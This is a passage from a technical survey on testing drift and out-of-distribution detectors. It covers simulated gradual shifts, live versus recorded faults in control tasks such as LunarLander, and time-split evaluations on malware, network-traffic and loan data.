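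Suppose the roadside detector flags 5% of ordinary vehicles and 80% of cargo bikes, and the share of bikes rises by one percentage point per 1,000 vehicles. A monitor that is given this slope and adds up the evidence from the flags reaches the threshold of 13.8 used earlier after about 4,300 vehicles. By then, 4.3% of the traffic is bikes and about 92 have passed. The detector has flagged about 74 of them, but also about 210 ordinary vehicles. Individual bikes are easy to catch, but the monitor needs this many vehicles to establish that flags are more frequent than usual.

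The unseen digit is completely new from its first appearance, so these streams represent only one form of gradual shift. They can't show how a monitor handles a slow change in every image.

Researchers on concept drift have standard tools for producing a rising share. Massive Online Analysis (MOA), an open-source toolkit for data streams, joins an old source and a new one with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The probability that the input at time t comes from the new source is

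P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − t₀)/w)),

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w is its width. With the midpoint at the 50,000th vehicle and a width of 20,000, the mixture changes as follows:

| Vehicle | Share from the new source |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.8% |
| 40,000 | 12% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 60,000 | 88% |
| 70,000 | 98% |

A small width makes the change almost sudden, and chaining several sigmoids can bring back an earlier source. The formula works with any two sources, so researchers could use it to mix real photographs.

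However, the curve has no definite start, which complicates measuring delay. If an evaluator counts from the midpoint, an alarm at vehicle 42,000 is a false alarm, even though 17% of inputs already come from the new source. If they count from the first input, when the share is about 0.005%, almost any alarm looks late. So two studies could use the same stream and detector and report very different delays.

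Mixing sources also produces no intermediate images. Halfway through a change from July to December, the stream alternates between bright and dark pictures, with none of medium brightness.

Some of MOA's other generators do create intermediate states. One draws points around a set of moving centres, so the inputs drift. Another, the rotating hyperplane, draws inputs from a fixed distribution while slowly rotating the boundary that decides their labels. This is gradual concept shift, which an OOD detector can't detect. Before using a generator from this field, a researcher has to check whether it changes the input distribution.

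### How close the streams come to deployment

The streams differ in what they change and in what researchers measure on them:

| Stream | What changes | Schedule | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN-C | Appearance | Jumps between severe corruptions | Accuracy |
| Rising and falling severity | Appearance | Five whole levels, up and down | Accuracy |
| CCC | Mixture of two corruptions | Steps of 0.25 at nearly constant difficulty | Accuracy |
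| Rotated or corrupted ID and OOD data | Appearance of both groups | Small steps with some jumps | AUROC and accuracy |
| OODD's temporal drift | Source of the OOD images | Jumps between datasets | AUROC |
| Unseen digit | Share of a new class | Gradual rise | Delay and false alarms |
| MOA's sigmoid | Share of a new source | S-shaped rise | Varies between studies |

In simulated streams, as in deployment, earlier inputs affect later performance. A long stream can reveal a model gradually ruined by its own updates, a reset that discards useful knowledge, or a dictionary that fills up with old novelties.

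The tests with the smoothest changes in appearance measure only accuracy, while the test with the most useful alarm metrics uses images that are either familiar or entirely new. Real traffic would combine gradual changes in appearance with new kinds of objects. In December, the camera records familiar vans in poor light and a growing number of cargo bikes, and the detector should respond differently to each. Wu and colleagues include both kinds of input but do not measure false alarms over time or the delay before a warning.

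Press and colleagues also chose the speeds, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images per step, to cover a range rather than to match records of how fast fog forms or lenses get dirty. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a method that works at all three speeds could still fail on a shift that takes a year or twenty minutes.

Most of the streams also draw each image independently, while a real camera records runs of similar images, such as a line of lorries leaving a warehouse. Lim and colleagues tested part of this difference by clustering the CIN-C classes in time. The accuracy of ROID with adaptive resets fell only slightly, from 49.5% without clustering to 49.1% with it. Clustering could affect a monitor that raises alarms more, because correlated scores make false alarms more common.

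## Simulations in which the system affects its own inputs

Unlike the roadside camera, which doesn't affect which vehicle it classifies next, a controller such as the software that drives a car takes actions that help determine its next inputs. If the car brakes in fog, its camera records the road from a different place than if it had kept going. A fault can therefore change the controller's later inputs by changing its actions.

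For this reason, adding a fault to a recording can give misleading results. Suppose a self-driving van measures its distance from the centre of the lane and, at each step, steers back by half the distance it measures. A loose sensor then adds an error that grows by 1 cm per step. The table compares a recording of a normal drive, with the error added afterwards, and a live run in which the van steers by the faulty readings:

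| Step | Sensor error | Reading, edited recording | Reading, live run | True distance from centre, live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| 50 | 50 cm | 50 cm | 2 cm | 48 cm |
| 100 | 100 cm | 100 cm | 2 cm | 98 cm |

In the edited recording, the reading climbs to a metre, and almost any detector would flag it. But in the live run, the van keeps steering to cancel the error, so the reading settles at 2 cm while the van leaves its lane. Feedback can also make a fault easier to detect if a small error pushes the system into states it never reached in training.

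### Recorded and live faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors with both kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for speed of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step, the craft fires its left, main or right engine, or does nothing. A policy is the rule that picks an action from the state. The researchers trained one policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and then kept it fixed.

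They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs with each of nine faults. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault always begins at step 166. Five of the faults alter a recording of a normal run:

- **Noise:** random errors in every reading
- **Dropout:** readings that randomly drop to zero
- **Broken correlation:** some readings shuffled in time, so that they no longer fit the others
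- **Regime switch:** a sudden shift in the average and spread of the readings
- **Delay:** readings that are up to 10 steps old.

The other four act while the policy is flying. A stuck actuator repeats one engine command whatever the policy chooses. The remaining three change the dynamics, meaning how the craft moves. The simulation calculates the normal change in the state over one step, multiplies it by a factor, and continues from the result. With severity σ between 0 and 1, the sudden fault sets this factor to 1 + 1.5σ at once. A third version applies the same factor only when the policy fires the main engine. For gradual drift, which represents wear such as a loss of lubricant, the factor is

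1 + 1.5σ × min(k/200, 1),

where k is the number of steps since the fault began. At σ = 0.8, for example, the factor rises by 0.006 per step from 1 to 2.2, then stays there for the last 134 steps.

Mittag and colleagues consider recordings good enough for testing a monitor on faulty readings. This is reasonable if the monitor has its own sensors. If the controller relies on the same faulty readings, as the van's does, the fault would also change the controller's actions, and a test on recordings leaves out that change.

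### Comparing scores from the same timestep

During a normal landing, the craft descends, slows down and touches the ground, so a detector's scores may rise even if nothing is wrong. Comparing scores after step 166 with scores before it would then give a high AUROC unrelated to the fault.

Mittag and colleagues measured this effect with a null run. They took normal flights, labelled everything after step 166 as faulty, and computed the AUROC, which should be about 0.5 if time has no effect on the scores. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how fast similar stretches of movement grow apart, reached 0.812. Five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

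Their main results therefore use a stricter comparison. For each faulty run, they made a clean run with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's random choices, and compared the scores after the fault began with the clean run's scores at the same timesteps. The average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the normal course of a landing.

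They also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the null AUROC from the raw AUROC and adds 0.5. This can penalise good detectors. A detector with a null AUROC of 0.675 can't get a corrected score above 0.825, even if it separates the faulty steps perfectly.

The same-timestep comparison controls for time but not for the craft's state. After a live fault, the two flights diverge, and one craft may be on the ground while the other is still in the air. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include this difference because the fault causes it.

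The method also needs a simulator that can repeat a run. LunarLander repeats a run exactly when no fault is present, but Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) point out in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Researchers using CARLA would therefore need several fault-free drives as controls to separate the effect of a fault from random variation.

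### Ranking and delay

The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults, using the same-timestep comparison for AUROC. Delay is in steps, and a run with no alarm counts as 334:

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 |
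| Kernel density | How rare a state is among normal ones | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | How far several prediction models differ | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error after compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal input, adjusted for its usual spread | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar movements grow apart | 0.539 | 262 |
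| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the normal average | 0.495 | 146 |

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) had the best AUROC and the longest delay. Its threshold is its highest score on the normal steps set aside for calibration. Most other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores, which is easier to exceed. PEDM usually scored faulty steps above clean ones, but seldom high enough to raise an alarm.

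The results for each fault show the same conflict, mainly among the live ones:

| Fault | Applied to | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Recording | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Recording | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Recording | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Regime switch | Recording | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Recording | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
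| Stuck actuator | Live run | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | Live run | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Gradual drift | Live run | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| Change tied to the main engine | Live run | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |

The four nearly perfect results all come from edited recordings. The recorded and live faults also differ, so the recordings may not be the only reason for the high scores. But independent noise makes readings jump in ways a real craft's motion couldn't, and a detector can find these jumps without modeling how a controller would respond.

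PEDM had the best AUROC for all three changes in dynamics, but for the change tied to the main engine, it never raised an alarm in time to be useful. For gradual drift, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the faulty steps would also flag 49% of the clean ones.

The mild early part of the ramp is enough to explain why AUROC was lower for gradual drift than for the sudden change, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that slow change is harder to detect at a given severity. Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on sudden changes of different sizes, and its AUROC rose from 0.608 at σ = 0.1 to 0.927 at σ = 0.8. If the gradual fault also ended at σ = 0.8, weighting these results by the time the ramp spends at each severity gives an AUROC of about 0.84, slightly below the measured 0.869.

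The shortest delays also need careful interpretation, because a detector can raise an early alarm by chance. If 1 in 100 clean scores crosses a detector's threshold and the scores are independent, the detector will raise an alarm within 81 steps in 56% of runs with no fault. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the change tied to the main engine, but its AUROC there was 0.470, so its alarms were probably not a response to the fault. A fair comparison of delays would require setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate.

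### Why CUSUM did badly on gradual drift

Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do well on gradual drift because it accumulates small deviations. On that fault, however, PEDM had the highest AUROC and the time-series features gave the fastest alarms. The paper does not report CUSUM's AUROC for gradual drift, but its average over all nine faults was at chance level.

A possible reason is that CUSUM's total tends to grow during an ordinary landing, since it scored 0.637 on normal flights in the null run. The theory behind CUSUM assumes that scores keep the same distribution until the fault begins, and a landing breaks that assumption. CUSUM also isn't designed to optimise AUROC. A better test of the theory would subtract the normal trend first, then measure the delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.

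*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar problem with simulated walking and running robots. CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is unsuited to monitoring prediction errors, because they vary during normal movement. CUSUM's settings may also matter, because the usual settings would produce a false alarm in most of Hong's 1,000-step runs even on stable data.

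### Failure before detection

Hong's main experiments apply gradual sensor drift while the robot is moving. After 300 normal steps, an error that grows by ε per step is added to the velocity readings, and the policy acts on these readings. A model trained on normal movement predicts each next state, and three kinds of detector monitor the model's squared prediction error. Hong tested four robots at 16 drift rates, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

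The share of runs with an alarm rose sharply from near 0 to near 100% as the drift rate increased. The drift rate at which this rise occurred varied about tenfold between detector settings. It also depended on the robot, but using a more accurate prediction model hardly changed it.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05 it fell after 25 steps on average and no detector raised an alarm, partly because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is a fragile test case because it fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. Still, the result shows why detection delay has to be compared with the time to failure, which can't be measured from an edited recording.

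Hong also reports that all the detectors missed an error that rose and fell every 100 steps, and calls such drift fundamentally invisible. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, because at ε = 0.01 the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of the run, while the repeating drift never exceeds 0.01. Hong attributes the missed detections to positive and negative errors cancelling out, but squared errors increase in both directions. The result suggests that recurring shifts may be hard to detect, but it doesn't prove that they can't be detected.

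### Weather in driving simulators

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of gradual change in driving, used recorded drives. It generated drives in clear weather with CARLA, then used image-editing software to add slowly increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness to 27 of them. The car can't slow down in response because the weather was added after the drive was recorded.

Their detector works on clips of 16 frames. Its network learns from normal clips to recognise changes to a clip's timing, such as reversing it, shuffling it or doubling its speed. If the network makes a large error on a new clip, the clip probably differs from the training data. The method compares the error with errors on other normal clips, repeats this with 20 random alterations, and combines the results into one score.

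In darkness, CODiT had an AUROC of 0.989 and an average delay of 1.4 clips. A detector based on how pixels move between frames had an AUROC of 0.751 and a delay of 85 clips. In fog and snow, CODiT's delay was zero, which is surprisingly short for weather that builds up from nothing. The weather may already have been visible in the first clip that counted as OOD, or the editing software may have left traces that CODiT detected.

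CODiT limits the probability of a false alarm on a single normal clip, if that clip and the calibration clips are independent. The guarantee does not cover a whole drive, because the method reuses the same calibration clips for every decision.

Kaur and colleagues also used real videos of cars, in which "drift" means skidding. They treated straight driving as ID and skids as OOD, and one version of CODiT reached an AUROC of 0.908. A single frame of a skid can look normal, so a detector has to use the order of the frames. This result is evidence that sequences help, but skids are sudden, so it provides little evidence about slow change.

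More recent driving studies run the controller live, but they don't test detection under gradual change. Bulat and colleagues vary one factor at a time, such as the gap between two parked cars, over as many as 14 fixed settings. *Fail2Drive* (2026) compares only two conditions, pairing each altered route with a normal one at the same location, which serves a purpose similar to the clean runs in LunarLander. Neither study has a shift that grows during a drive. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does change CARLA's weather during a drive, while a monitor calculates how confident the system should be. But the monitor receives the weather as an input, so it doesn't have to detect the change.

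Live driving tests also need a measure of success that doesn't penalize correct alarms. The usual driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for collisions and other violations. When parked cars blocked the road completely, Bulat and colleagues found that one system stopped and scored 39.1, while another hit the cars as it pushed past and scored 54.5. If an alarm made the car stop, a correct alarm could therefore lower the score.

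### Heat and wear in robot arms

Robot arms can change through use. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, heated a real arm by running it under load and tested how often it could lift an object, with 20 trials per condition. It succeeded in every trial when cool, in 75% when the shoulder motor was above 50°C, and in 70% when the wrist was hot too. A correction based on the motors' temperature, current and voltage raised the success rate to 85% in both hot conditions. Without the correction, the two hot conditions differ by only one trial, so the study can't show how performance falls as heat builds up.

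*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) tests robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions, simulating worn joints, heavy loads and heating at five severities. With heavy loads, the success rate of a controller designed to compensate for execution errors fell from 84.3% at the lowest severity to 56.8% at the highest. Success rates fell most on the longest tasks, because errors accumulate as the robot acts. Neither study measures whether a detector would have raised an alarm before the robot started to fail.

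Real robots also wear at different speeds. Sagar and Senanayake cite a team whose two-armed robot did much worse when retested some weeks later. The team attributed the decline to wear in a few joints. In contrast, *AutoEval* (2025) reports similar results from robot tests two months apart and very little ageing. Its operators limited the force on the joints and rested the motors for 20 minutes every six hours.

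### What LunarLander leaves out

LunarLander has only eight state variables, far fewer than the number of pixels in a camera image. All the results come from one policy, and another policy might compensate better for the same fault, which could make the fault less harmful and harder to detect. With 20 runs per fault, small differences between detectors are uncertain.

Every fault begins at step 166, so the benchmark tests only one stage of the flight. The evaluators need to know the starting time to measure detection delay, but they could vary it between runs. They also apply one fault at a time, but a robot outdoors may have worn joints, a dirty camera and bad weather together. The detectors score each flight after it ends, so an alarm can't trigger a safer controller and change what happens next.

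## Dated records from real use

Records collected over several years contain changes that nobody designed, in the order they happened, whereas in a simulation researchers decide how fast a fault grows and what else stays constant. Such records exist in computer security and lending, where each case has a date and people usually find out later what the right answer was.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

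A time-split test uses the dates to imitate deployment:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train the model only on earlier data.
2. Divide the later data into periods, such as months or years.
3. Test the model on each period and report each result separately.
4. If the operator would update the system in use, retrain it between periods, again using only data from before the period under test.

If the roadside camera's developers split a year of images at random, some December images will end up in the training data, so the classifier will already have been trained on dark afternoons. If they train only on images taken up to the end of September, the first dark afternoons will appear in the test set, as they would in real use. The developers must also make every other choice, including the input features, the threshold and the settings of any drift monitor, using only data from before the cut-off.

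Malware researchers have a particular reason to use this test. Malicious apps come in families of closely related variants. A random split puts a few members of nearly every family in the training data, and the classifier then recognises their relatives in the test. In use, it also faces families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2018) that this problem, together with unrealistic proportions of malware, had inflated published results. Some of those results reached an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of malware that the classifier catches:

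F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

### The rules of TESSERACT

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two classifiers on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. The tests follow three rules:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
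2. Within each test period, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use.

The second rule prevents a classifier from using the age of apps as a shortcut. If the malware dates from 2014 and the harmless apps from 2017, a classifier can separate them by the version of Android they were written for. Held-out dataset tests for images carry the same risk, since two collections can differ in age as well as content.

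For the third rule, Kan and colleagues found estimates of the share of malware among Android apps that mostly ranged from 6% to 10%, and they settled on about 10%. The table shows F1 with that share in both the training and the test data:

| How the apps were divided | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in ten rotating parts | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
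| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules followed | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Drebin's realistic score, measured under the rules, was little more than half its score with a random split. Breaking the second rule lowered the score even further, so a faulty split doesn't always raise a classifier's score.

The share of malware in the test data can have an even larger effect. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on data with 90% malware, its F1 was 0.39 on test data with 10% malware and 0.80 on test data with 90%. As with the roadside detector's alarms, precision rises with the share of positive cases even if the error rates stay the same, and F1 rises with it.

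These tests measure accuracy, and neither classifier can flag an app as unfamiliar. A new malware family changes what the apps look like, but "malicious" is still the correct label, so the shift is mostly covariate.

### How the decline unfolded

Kan and colleagues summarise performance after the cut-off with the area under time (AUT). For N monthly scores F(1) to F(N), it is

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (F(k) + F(k + 1))/2,

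where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. This is an average in which the first and last months count half. Over the 48 months from 2015 to 2018, AUT was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin, with no retraining after 2014.

A four-year average conceals most of what happened. These are Drebin's AUT values for each quarter:

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
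| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Performance held for nine months, fell by a third within two quarters, recovered slightly and fell again. It then climbed unevenly for more than a year before falling sharply in the final quarter, which accounted for about two thirds of the total decline from 0.75 to 0.14. A trend fitted to the first three quarters would have predicted almost no loss, and one fitted to 2017 and most of 2018 would have predicted further improvement. Some of the movement is noise, especially in late 2016, when the researchers had fewer apps to test.

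Drebin's recall fell before its precision, which stayed stable for about 24 months while the classifier missed more and more malware. Over those two years, its precision averaged 0.85 and its recall 0.49. Staff who checked only the apps it flagged would have found that most were malware, but would have had no sign that it was missing about half of all malware.

Kan and colleagues concluded that the two methods performed about equally over the full period of the larger record, whereas the 2018 study had suggested that deep learning withstands drift better. DeepDrebin was slightly ahead over the first 24 months, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61, but it fell behind in the third year.

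### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) applies a time split to anomaly detection, which is closer to what an OOD detector does. The data come from 348 Kyoto University honeypots, machines that pose as vulnerable computers to attract attackers. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent. Ordinary traffic counts as ID in every year, however much it has changed since training, and attacks count as OOD.

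They trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on other traffic from those years, on a "near" period from 2011 to 2013 and on a "far" period from 2014 to 2015. They computed AUROC within each year and then averaged over the years in each period. The table shows six of the eleven detectors:

| Detector | What it measures | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
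| Deep SVDD | Distance from a learned centre of the training data | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around a point, compared with its neighbours | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts separate a point from the rest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| COPOD | How extreme the feature values are | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| BERT-style network | How poorly hidden features can be predicted from the others | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
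| Autoencoder | Error after compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |

In the far period, ten of the eleven detectors scored below 0.5. Four were within 0.01 of chance, and the other seven scored between 0.20 and 0.35, so they usually rated ordinary traffic as stranger than attacks. The passage of time was enough to cause the same kind of reversal that full-spectrum tests on images produced when known classes appeared in a new style.

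Dragoi and colleagues found that ordinary traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the training data, while attacks from those years resembled ordinary traffic from the training years. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic (requests that turn website names into addresses) rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

That jump does not fit easily with their argument that natural shift is gradual, while artificial tests usually contain sudden changes. In their month-by-month results, the BERT-style network's performance on ordinary traffic declined slowly for years and then dropped suddenly just before the far period.

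Dragoi and colleagues also trained a new network each year to imitate the previous year's network while fitting the new data. This improved AUROC by about 3% on average over ordinary training, which is small compared with the losses in the table.

AnoShift doesn't measure whether a monitor would have noticed the change in traffic. It also breaks the third TESSERACT rule, because 89.5% of the honeypot traffic is attacks. That proportion doesn't affect AUROC, but the precision of any alarm would be far lower on an ordinary network.

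### Twelve years of Android malware

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, used a similar division for about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and kept the last month of each year for an ID test. The near period is 2016–2017 and the far period is 2018–2025. This is again mainly a test of accuracy. The results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, were:

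| Period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

Within these periods, Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, a partial recovery from 2019 to 2022, and another drop from 2023 to 2024. The standard deviation of F1 in the near period was 0.282. If nearly all of that spread comes from the difference between the two years, F1 was about 0.87 in 2016 and 0.32 in 2017, and the share of missed malware rose from about 20% to about 80%.

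The classifier's F1 dropped in 2017 because it failed to recognise most of the new malware. The smaller share of malware in that year's data, 22% against 41% in 2016, can't explain the drop. If the classifier had kept its 2016 error rates, its F1 in 2017 would still have been about 0.84.

The later drop is much weaker evidence of drift. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but could find very little recent malware that met their definition. The table shows what F1 would be if LightGBM's error rates stayed at their 2018–2025 averages throughout:

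| Year | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | F1 with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41,648 | 44,768 | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 46,462 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 794 | 47,633 | 0.34 |
| 2025 | 23 | 44,640 | 0.03 |

F1 would fall steeply after 2023 even if the classifier and the nature of the malware stayed the same, because malware makes up a smaller share of the samples. A yearly F1 curve is therefore misleading unless that share is constant. Haque and colleagues chose a balanced dataset so that models would see many kinds of malware, but recent malware samples are scarce, so the dataset is balanced only in some years.

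The feature selection also uses some later information. Haque and colleagues selected the 4,561 features from training portions of every year's data, so a model trained on 2013 and 2014 uses features chosen partly from apps from the 2020s, which a developer in 2014 couldn't have seen. Kan and colleagues selected their features using only 2014 data. The effect is probably small compared with the drop in 2017.

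Haque and colleagues also used CADE to detect drift in LAMDA. CADE learns a compact representation of apps and marks a new app as drifted if it lies unusually far from the centre of each known class. They report that drifted apps lie clearly further from the centres than the others, but this is expected because CADE defines drift by that distance. In a separate test of classification with CADE, F1 was 0.89 on API Graph, an older collection covering 2012 to 2018, and 0.44 on LAMDA. The share of harmless apps flagged rose from 1% to 17%. These results show that a method can work on one record and fail on another from the same field, but they don't include a detection delay.

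### Distance in time is not distance in distribution

Models often don't do worse as time passes, even though the labels "near" and "far" suggest they should. Drebin scored higher in the third quarter of 2018 than in the first quarter of 2016. The BERT-style network in AnoShift did slightly better on 2011–2013 than on the years it had trained on, partly because it handled some of the earlier attacks badly. On API Graph, LightGBM's F1 was 0.67 one year after the ID test and averaged 0.68 over the following four years.

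In LAMDA, three of the four classifiers had a higher AUROC in the far period than in the near one, although F1 fell for all four. The AUROC differences are small compared with the variation between years, but they suggest that the classifiers didn't get worse at ranking the apps and that much of the further decline in F1 came from the threshold and the changing share of malware.

Measuring the distance between distributions doesn't solve the problem either. Haque and colleagues compared the features of apps from each pair of years and found that they generally differed more when the years were further apart. By that measure, apps from 2020 should be further from the training data than apps from 2017, yet the classifiers did better on the 2020 apps. The harm from a shift can depend more on how much the classifier relies on the changed features than on how much those features changed.

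Counting new kinds of malware doesn't explain the pattern much better. The share of malicious apps that had no relatives elsewhere in LAMDA rose from 13% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, which fits the drop. But the share reached 66% in 2020, during the recovery.

The roadside camera's images from next July may be closer to the training data than its images from this December. So an evaluator can't judge the severity of a shift by the months since training, and has to measure both the change in the classifier's inputs and its accuracy.

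### Malicious domain names

Malware on an infected computer often needs to contact its operators. It may use a domain generation algorithm, which produces long lists of possible domain names, so that it doesn't depend on one website that the authorities could shut down. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) tested classifiers designed to recognise these names from their spelling alone.

The dataset combines popular legitimate domains from 2017 to 2025 with malicious names from an archive of reverse-engineered domain-generation algorithms. Without duplicates, it contains about 49 million legitimate names and 149 million malicious ones. Both groups change over time. About a third of the entries on a list of the million most popular sites are replaced within a year, and some newer algorithms produce pronounceable names that look legitimate.

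Lee and colleagues trained three existing classifiers separately on each year of data and tested each resulting model on that year and every later one. The share of malicious names missed rose sharply as the gap between training and test years grew. Models trained on 2023 data made few errors at first but deteriorated within a year or two, which suggests that yearly retraining gives only brief protection.

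That conclusion may depend on when new algorithms appeared. The archive's data contained 81 families of algorithms by the end of 2023 and 148 by the end of 2024, so 67 families were new to the models trained on 2023 data. Those models might have lasted longer if fewer families had appeared that year. Part of the increase may also reflect how the archive dates its entries.

Lee and colleagues designed their own classifier to be less sensitive to drift. It processes each name both as single characters and as larger fragments. They first pretrained it on unlabelled names to fill in hidden pieces, restore shuffled names to their proper order and judge whether a name had been shuffled, then trained it to identify malicious names. Trained on 2017–2019 data, it reached an F1 of 0.965 on names from 2020 to 2025, even though 83 of the families appeared only in the test. A version that used only fragments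 scored 0.951, and one that used only characters scored 0.939.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can stay accurate when the new cases share some structure with the old ones. But Lee and colleagues compared the versions on the 2020–2025 test data. If they used those results to choose the final design, data from later years influenced a model that was supposed to use only data through 2019.

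The test data also contain a very high share of malicious names, so the classifier's precision would be much lower on a network where such names are rare.

### Loans from 2010 to 2018

Lending changes for other reasons, such as changes in the economy and in the rules for granting credit. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued through 2009 and tested it on loans from each of the next nine years.

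They compared four ways of maintaining the model. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed default rates, but leaves the ranking of borrowers essentially unchanged. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks borrowers who default above those who repay. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates:

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Updates in nine years |
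|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | None |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 recalibrations |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 9 retrainings |
| Update when a monitor detects drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

Without updates, the model's ranking of borrowers got gradually worse after 2012. Retraining every year helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of newer data from that of a larger training set.

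The monitor compares each feature's distribution in the current year with its distribution over recent years, usually the last three, and averages the differences. A moderate average difference leads to recalibration only if calibration has also become poor, while a large one leads to retraining. With a single retraining, this policy achieved about 60% of the gain from retraining every year.

That result is weaker than it looks, because Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of thresholds on the same nine years and picked a favourable one, which a lender in 2010 couldn't have done. A fair test would choose the thresholds on the early years and keep them fixed for the later ones. Rahman and Tabassum also give two different pairs of values for the thresholds they chose.

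The timing of the labels raises a similar problem. To recalibrate the model for 2015, they use the outcomes of all loans issued in 2014. A loan issued in December 2014 might not default until 2016, so a real lender would not yet have had all those outcomes.

The study mainly tests accuracy and calibration. It uses a drift signal but doesn't report false alarms or how long the monitor takes to respond to a change.

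One of its calculations suggests that the drift may have been gradual. For the model without updates, AUROC and calibration error together changed by an average of 0.032 from one year to the next. When Rahman and Tabassum resampled the years in random order, 95% of the averages fell between 0.033 and 0.078. Neighbouring years were therefore more alike than randomly chosen ones, but with only nine years of data, this is suggestive evidence at best.

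### Collections from several fields

*Wild-Time* (2022) brings together seven dated datasets from different fields so that researchers can test whether a method works on more than one kind of change. Most earlier dated collections served a single application, such as predicting patients' health or identifying where a photograph was taken. Its Eval-Stream protocol is for models that keep learning as new data arrive. The benchmark is meant to help develop models that stay accurate over time, so a good result on it is little evidence of whether a detector would raise an alarm.

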